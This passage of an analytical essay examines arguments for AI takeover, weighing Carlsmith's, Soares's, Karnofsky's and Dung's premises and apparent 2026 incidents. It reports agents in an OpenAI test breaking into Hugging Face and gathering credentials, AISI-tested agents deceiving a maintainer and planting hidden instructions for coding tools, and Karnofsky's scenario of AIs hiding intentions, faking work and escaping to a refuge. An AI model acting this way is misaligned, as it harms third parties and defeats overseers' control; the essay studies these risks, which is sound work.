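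This incident bears on the feasibility objection because it combined capability, access and motive without any plan for a takeover. Hundreds of agents working together could do things that a single agent probably couldn't. They broke into a real company, which is better evidence of capability than success on a simulated network without defenders. Mistakes in how OpenAI isolated the agents gave them their initial access, and their motive was a test score. People also had chances to intervene. Agents had used similar message boards in training since May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

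Most of the agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The incident therefore doesn't show whether such a group would fight a determined attempt to shut it down. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse the transcripts, and say they can't rule out that it misled them.

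### The UK institute's 122 runs

Later that month, AISI had a similar problem in its own hacking tests. In 10 of 122 runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards against hacking misuse switched off, took the other two.

According to Scientific American, AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they didn't escape from anything. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried persistently, and possibly deceptively, to get a software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it. Other agents sent people malicious files or planted hidden instructions for AI coding systems. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

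Deceiving someone to solve a puzzle is cheating. Some agents also left accounts that later agents could reuse, which would be pursuing an instrumental goal if they did it for that purpose. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. An agent that believed the whole internet was part of the exercise would be dangerous, but its behaviour would reveal less about its willingness to harm anyone.

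Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. The name fits cheating well, but it doesn't imply a desire to rule.

### Instrumental goals or badly designed tests?

An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot". On this reading, the events of July confirm that instrumental goals arise in practice. The agents collected credentials and took control of servers because it seemed useful, though nobody had asked them to.

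Alternatively, the agents may have been pursuing a narrow task in a badly designed test. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible problems, weakened their safeguards and did not fully isolate them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims in a contents heading that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. A commenter on the *Planned Obsolescence* essay suggests that a system trying very hard to complete a task may benefit from communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator.

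That comment is almost a definition of an instrumental goal, so the two readings conflict less than they seem to. Even a badly designed test can show that a system will seek access when access helps. The readings differ on whether the behaviour would persist under better conditions and extend to other goals. Both July incidents involved hacking challenges, where the task is to break into systems, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about a very wide range of goals.

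Developers could find out by running the same agents on many unrelated tasks, in a secure copy of a realistic workplace, with clear rules and an honest way to report that a task can't be done. The readings predict different results:

| Situation | Narrow task pursuit | More general seeking of access |
|---|---|---|
| An honest route is open | Agents rarely break the rules | Agents still gather forbidden access |
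| Access is useless for the present task | Agents ignore it | Agents collect it for later |
| The task is finished | Agents give up what they gained | Agents try to keep it |
| A clear order to stop arrives | Agents comply | Agents delay or evade it |

The most informative observation would be an agent keeping forbidden access after finishing its task, with no instruction or further assignment to explain it. If agents did this across unrelated tasks, poor test design would no longer be a good explanation. The existing evidence leans towards narrow pursuit of the assigned task, since agents misbehaved less when the rules were clearer or the shortcuts were useless. In the Gemini follow-up, however, reminders didn't eliminate the misbehaviour.

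Investigators would also need to know what the training had rewarded. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances. The August investigation covered neither question. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face refused to trick a researcher by email, but a Mythos 5 agent may have tried to deceive a software maintainer. It therefore isn't clear what such systems would refuse to do to people.

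Even agents that passed all these tests might behave differently if they had a real opportunity to take over. None of the systems in these studies had a realistic chance of gaining control of the world. A system that would attempt a takeover only if it had at least a 50 percent chance of success would therefore have made no attempt, just like a system that would refuse at any odds.

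## What must an argument state to avoid the assumption?

Nobody can yet distinguish a system that is waiting for better odds from one that would never attempt a takeover. Anyone who predicts a takeover therefore has to state their assumptions about the system's motive and about everything else a takeover requires that intelligence doesn't supply. Stating these assumptions makes the argument longer and gives critics more to disagree with.

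### Six premises for takeover and one for extinction

An argument that doesn't rest on intelligence alone could use these premises:

1. Ability: people will build AI systems that can do certain stated things, such as breaking into well-defended networks or running a research programme for months.
2. Access: operators will give these systems the connections, money and authority that a takeover requires, or the systems will be able to get them from where they start.
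3. Motive: some of the systems will prefer an attempt to their best benign alternative, at the odds they believe they face.
4. Superior means: everything on the attacking side, including machines, money and human helpers, will be enough to overcome the people and AI systems that oppose it.
5. Failed correction: people will not withdraw the access, repair the motives or switch the systems off while they still can.
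6. Permanence: people will never regain control.
7. Extinction: the systems will kill everyone, deliberately or as a side effect, including people in isolated communities, and no human help that they still need will stand in the way.

If the first six are true, AI systems take over and humanity loses control for good. Only someone who claims that everyone will die needs the seventh.

Someone can deny any one of these and accept the rest. Barnett, who thinks an AI with alien values would usually do better by selling its labour, denies Motive. Grace doubts that one somewhat superhuman mind could outdo a whole society, which counts against Superior means. In 2016 Schmidt expected people to notice the danger and turn the computers off, so he denied Failed correction.

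The premises answer the feasibility objection as follows:

| Part of the objection | Premises that answer it |
|---|---|
| Takeover needs capability | Ability, Superior means |
| Takeover needs deployment | Access |
| Takeover needs will | Motive |
| Extinction needs more than takeover | Extinction |

Capability needs two premises because whether a system wins depends on its opponents as well as its own abilities. A system that could break into any company network of 2026 might fail against the defences of 2036. The objection is about what an AI would need, so the table omits Failed correction and Permanence, which are premises about what people would do.

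The word "power" can also hide a gap between the premises. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. Money counts as power in his sense because it helps with many goals. But an AI that earned ten billion dollars would have a great deal of power without taking any control from governments. An argument that shows only that AI systems will become powerful therefore doesn't establish Superior means.

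The list covers only deliberate takeover. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a catastrophe that starts with human misuse can involve a system that works exactly as its user intended, so an argument for that danger needs no premise about the system's motive. The same is true of gradual disempowerment. Disproving Motive would therefore defeat the argument for deliberate takeover without reducing either of the other dangers.

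### Carlsmith's version, with numbers

The best-known argument of this kind is in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It concerns "APS systems", which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

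| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
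| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is correct, and Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. He can multiply the figures because each is conditional. The 40 percent for the fifth premise is his estimate for a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and he would presumably have given a much lower figure for the world of 2021. Thorstad restates the six premises without these conditions. The restated versions work well for asking whether each premise is true, but their probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

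Carlsmith's first premise covers Ability. The second and third deal with deployment, which is how he expects most systems to get access, and the third and fourth together cover Motive. The fifth covers Superior means, Failed correction and Permanence, and he gives it a single probability of 40 percent. The sixth concerns how bad the outcome would be. Someone might reject it because they expect the AI systems to create a good future, and still agree that humanity would lose control.

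He doesn't assume that intelligence is enough to support the fifth premise. He points out that a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from disempowering everyone. He lists eleven things that could decide whether a bid for power succeeds, including secrecy, computing power, automated factories and human labour, and describes obstacles a system could face with several of them. For example, a system trying to improve itself may need enormous computing power if its original training did, and a secret weapons programme needs buildings and equipment that people might notice. He also warns that a system better than the best individual human isn't necessarily better than the best human organisations, which would have AI tools of their own.

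Carlsmith's argument also does not require one AI to rule the world. Chimpanzees have no say in their future, even though no single human rules them. Similarly, if many AI systems competed with one another and people had no real influence over any of them, humanity would be disempowered even if no single AI was in control.

The total depends heavily on each number. It would be about 10 percent if the fifth were 80 percent instead of 40, and 1.3 percent if the fifth were 10 percent. Treating the first premise as certain, and changing nothing else, would raise the total to only 7.9 percent. Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for all the premises and got totals from about 1 to about 40 percent. He adds that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and that the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it.

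In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The update includes no new figures for the separate premises, but doubling either of the 40 percent estimates would have been enough to produce that increase.

### Does multiplying many stages understate the risk?

Nate Soares thinks 5 percent is much too low, and that the form of the argument helped produce it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he starts from a shorter version with three premises: people can build APS systems, safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and the dangerous ones disempower humanity. Carlsmith gives these premises probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. Soares gives about 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent.

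He objects to the form because of what he calls the "multi-stage fallacy". People like to look reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each stage of an argument a probability near 50 percent. Multiplying three such stages gives 12.5 percent, and multiplying six gives about 1.6 percent, whatever the argument is about. An author could therefore make any disaster look unlikely by dividing the argument into more stages.

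Soares's example of the error is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning his party's nomination, which Carlsmith also discusses. Suppose a candidate has to survive three stages, and there is an even chance that he is a very effective campaigner. If he is, he has a 90 percent chance at each stage, and if he isn't, he has a 10 percent chance. Before the race starts, his chance at each stage is 50 percent, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5 percent. But his real chance of surviving all three is about 36 percent, because surviving a stage is evidence that he is an effective campaigner. If he survives the first stage, his chance at the second is 82 percent, and if he survives that too, his chance at the third is 89 percent.

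Soares thinks that if the early stages of the AI risk story come true, whatever caused them will probably cause the later ones too. When he put his own numbers on all six premises, he got 69 percent, and he took the drop from 77 percent as a sign that he hadn't fully avoided the fallacy.

Carlsmith anticipated some of this in his report. He warns that people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. He also warns that a shorter argument can hide separate steps. In his reply to Soares, he gives the example of a person who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Anyone estimating the chance of that should multiply the probabilities. He thinks the argument about AI has at least two or three parts that reasonable people can doubt separately: that AI arrives, that making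 it safe is difficult, and that people fail and lose everything. If a hidden factor connects the stages, such as very fast progress or general incompetence in how the world handles the problem, he would rather make it a premise and give it a probability.

The reply is right that multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct answer, however many there are, and Soares is right about a psychological risk. But Carlsmith and Soares mostly disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems and about who would win. Replacing only Carlsmith's figures for these two questions, the third and fifth, with Soares's 90 and 95 percent raises the total from 5 to 27 percent.

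On the fifth premise, Soares expects few AI failures that cost trillions but leave humanity in charge. He thinks an AI's usefulness can rise suddenly as its thinking improves, so the first system able to do that much damage may be able to do far more. His usual example is tiny machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's blood and kill all people at once. He thinks an AI could design them by thought alone, since it could pay people over the internet to make the first components. Carlsmith replies that technologies usually improve gradually. The first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and crossing the Atlantic took many more years of work. He also finds it harder to describe a convincing AI victory that doesn't involve such machines, engineered diseases or almost unlimited hacking.

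Soares also expects people to waste any warning. He calls the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicts governments won't even stop the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling, but points to the reaction against nuclear power after much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thinks an AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and even threats to bomb computing centres. Soares partly agrees, but doubts an attack on that scale would leave any survivors.

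The Hugging Face attack was a far smaller warning than either of them had in mind, and OpenAI missed some of the signs that preceded it. The pauses later in 2026 show that companies can respond without a trillion-dollar disaster. But those pauses lasted only weeks, and Carlsmith's premise is about whether people could correct a much more capable system for as long as necessary.

Carlsmith moved towards Soares's view on the fifth premise. He wrote that he was thinking of revising his 40 percent estimate for it, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage might have more in common with a world of full disempowerment than that estimate implied.

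### Turning the argument round

Soares also argues that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, multiplying them gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival, so the same method now leads to a pessimistic estimate.

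This criticism of the habit is effective, but only if survival needs all three things. Carlsmith replies that humanity would surely have some chance without one of them. If that chance were 30 percent, the total chance of survival would rise from 22.5 to about 46 percent.

Soares gave a longer list of requirements for survival in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). A leading organisation must have enough time and a workable plan, researchers must solve the technical problem, and the organisation must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one. He admits that these are correlated, so the chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate chances. But he thinks they are correlated mainly through humanity's general competence, which he rates very low. He puts the risk of ruin at over 90 percent.

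One commenter, titotal, noticed that Soares's list of requirements takes for granted that an early rogue AI would win, without stating this as a premise. People could fail every requirement and still survive if the AI lost. In the terms of the seven-premise argument, showing that people will build a system with a dangerous motive doesn't show that its side will have Superior means.

Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, replies that human intelligence is poor. Most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, and a program overtook 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after playing against itself for about 72 hours. He calls this a strong hint, but not proof, that machines could far surpass people in science too. He then asks whether his points are enough to predict that an early system will be able to defeat humanity.

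They aren't enough by themselves, because they all concern Ability. They give some reason to expect a system that is much better at science, but they don't establish what laboratory it would have or who would be trying to stop it. Soares tries to supply what is missing with his account of machines designed by thought alone. That account may be wrong, but it is at least a claim that a chemist or an engineer could dispute.

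### Numbers instead of brilliance

In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky tries to make the case without assuming that AI is more intelligent than humans. He assumes AI systems about as able as people working remotely from a computer, and bases his conclusion on how many of them there would be.

The estimate starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky adapts figures from an earlier report by Cotra and assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for

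10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years. It could equally run 300 million copies for one year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

The result depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If human-level work took a hundred times as much computing per second, there would be about 3 million copies. That would still be a formidable workforce, but it would be less than a thousandth of the working-age population, and the argument would have to rely much more on how quickly the copies could multiply.

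Karnofsky then describes how such a population might win:

1. The company that built the system runs huge numbers of copies to earn money and do research.
2. Businesses and governments put AI systems to work throughout the economy, perhaps with control of robots and military drones. A few cause trouble, but most behave well while they wait for a good opportunity.
3. Some of them acquire a "headquarters", meaning property and servers that people can't easily shut down. Human allies might rent it for them. They might also stay on a company's own servers and fake the evidence that they are doing their jobs.
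4. The headquarters grows, builds or takes over weapons, and becomes dangerous to attack, as many small countries are now.
5. AI systems elsewhere join in, including those that people had hoped would defend them.

In the third step, Karnofsky takes access seriously. Until the systems had a refuge, people could attack the few places that hold most servers or cut off their power. He thinks restricting the number of copies wouldn't remove the danger, because a single escaped system could break into other computers, copy itself and recruit a few people to rent more computers.

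Soares might object to the starting point. He says he could do a great deal with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. Karnofsky's systems are more like the engineers, but the point still applies to tasks that no number of ordinary experts could complete. Millions of copies of one model might also share the same blind spots, which could make them less productive than the same number of different people. Carlsmith thinks copies might be better at coordinating and sharing information, which would help make up for this.

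Karnofsky's essay supplies much of Access and Superior means, and openly assumes the rest. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reason for later essays. This is a fair way to examine one premise at a time. But he also writes that anyone who accepts the conclusion should already worry about misaligned AI, before any analysis of its goals. Such a reader has good reason to want evidence about those goals, but the essay hasn't yet given them a reason to think an attack is likely.

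Coordination among the AIs matters just as much. Karnofsky dismisses the hope that rival AI systems would keep each other in check, saying that the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans are what matter. His conclusion follows only if the AIs are on the same side. If there were 300 million copies of a model and 10 percent joined a takeover, the other 270 million might help stop it. But copies of one model probably have similar dispositions, so nearly all of them might join, or almost none.

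Since 2022, the attack on Hugging Face has shown that about 700 agents running in parallel could cooperate on something forbidden without anyone organising them. But these agents had very similar tasks, faced the same obstacle and cooperated only for days. Karnofsky's argument needs systems from different companies, with different work and perhaps different goals, to cooperate for long enough to build a headquarters. Whoever runs the servers can also stop such a group all at once, as probably happened to most of the Hugging Face agents. A human army of 700 doesn't have this weakness, but Karnofsky's AI population would have it until the third step succeeded.

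### Shorter versions

*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Dung, 2024) rests on only four premises. First, by 2100 it will be practically possible to build AI that can permanently disempower humanity. Second, if people can build such AI, they will, because of incentives and coordination problems. Third, some of it will be misaligned, since alignment is hard and many groups may build such systems. Fourth, the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because doing so is useful for a large range of misaligned goals. Dung then reasons that if AI is able to disempower humanity and tries to, it will. Dung wants critics to be able to say exactly which premise they reject, and the argument makes that easy.

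The first premise of Dung's argument concerns the ability to disempower humanity, so the argument doesn't infer victory from intelligence. But that one premise has to cover Ability, Access, Superior means, Failed correction and Permanence. Dung supports it with the speed of progress in AI and the level current systems have reached. Those are good evidence of Ability, but much weaker evidence about whether people would shut a system down in time.

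The last step also assumes that a capable AI that tries will succeed. A chess player can be capable of beating the world champion and still lose most of their games. If "capable" means having a 30 percent chance of success, an AI that is capable and tries will usually fail. If it means certain to succeed against everything people might do, the step is valid, but the first premise becomes much harder to support.

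The premise about trying has a similar difficulty. In the definitions Thorstad quotes, Dung calls a model aligned if its goals correspond to those its designers want it to have, and misaligned otherwise. It is easy to believe that people will build systems that are misaligned in this broad sense, which covers even Thorstad's example of a harmless system that slightly overvalues green tea. But the fourth premise requires systems whose goals are wrong in a way that makes disempowering humanity worthwhile at the odds they face. An argument that uses "misaligned" for both kinds of system shows only that the first kind is likely, while its conclusion depends on the second.

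Dung's conclusion is permanent disempowerment, with extinction as one example. The four premises give no reason to think extinction is more likely than other forms of permanent disempowerment. A forecast of extinction would still need the seventh premise, which the RAND team's results suggest would be hard to support.

Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* instead warns that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether society is ready (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He also writes that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successors without human help.

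The first warning is mainly about Failed correction. It could come true if people used obedient AI systems badly, so it doesn't depend on any system wanting to take over. The second is about Ability, and if it is right, there will also be less time for correction. An argument from these two warnings to an AI takeover would still have to add Motive and Superior means. An argument about dictators with powerful AI would need a premise about human motives instead.

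### How a complete list can still fail

An author can state all seven premises and still get a misleading answer by treating them as independent. Better abilities make a system more useful, so its operators may give it more access. With more access it has a better chance of winning, and with a better chance an attempt may become worth the risk. In the following invented example, half of all systems are weaker and half are stronger:

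| | Weaker systems | Stronger systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have enough access | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Would then attempt a takeover | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Would then succeed | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| All three | 0.2% | 18% | 9.1% |

Multiplying the averages gives 4.2 percent, less than half the true figure of 9.1 percent. Averaging hides the fact that almost all the danger comes from the stronger systems.

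Multiplying averages can also give too high a figure, because people may restrict stronger systems. Anthropic withheld Mythos for months, and OpenAI barred its most capable models from the internet when it resumed training. If people reacted to strong systems by cutting their access to 5 percent, only 1.5 percent of those systems would meet all three conditions. The true average would then be 0.85 percent, but multiplying the new averages would give 1.3 percent. Anyone making the argument therefore has to state whether greater ability leads people to trust a system more or to restrict it, as well as that the conditions are correlated. The answer may differ between a careful company and a careless one.

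The other failure is to choose a definition that makes the premises true automatically. Soares prefers his own concept of "AI systems worth worrying about" to Carlsmith's APS systems. He means systems that can think long and deeply enough to reach the most dangerous technologies, and that resemble an alien mind more than an extension of a human's will. Carlsmith leaves that last part out of his concept because he wants to keep open whether such systems will be aligned once people can build them. Defining the systems as not being extensions of human will assumes much of what the argument about Motive is supposed to establish.

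An author can defend all seven premises by calling the system "superintelligent". A superintelligence, the author might say, would find a way to get access, outfight its opponents, foresee every attempt at correction and prevent any recovery. All seven premises then rest on the assumption that intelligence is enough, and a critic who doubts one of them has no separate evidence to examine.

An author may still choose a definition that strong, but then has to show that somebody will build a system that meets it. The same is true of a definition of intelligence that includes success.
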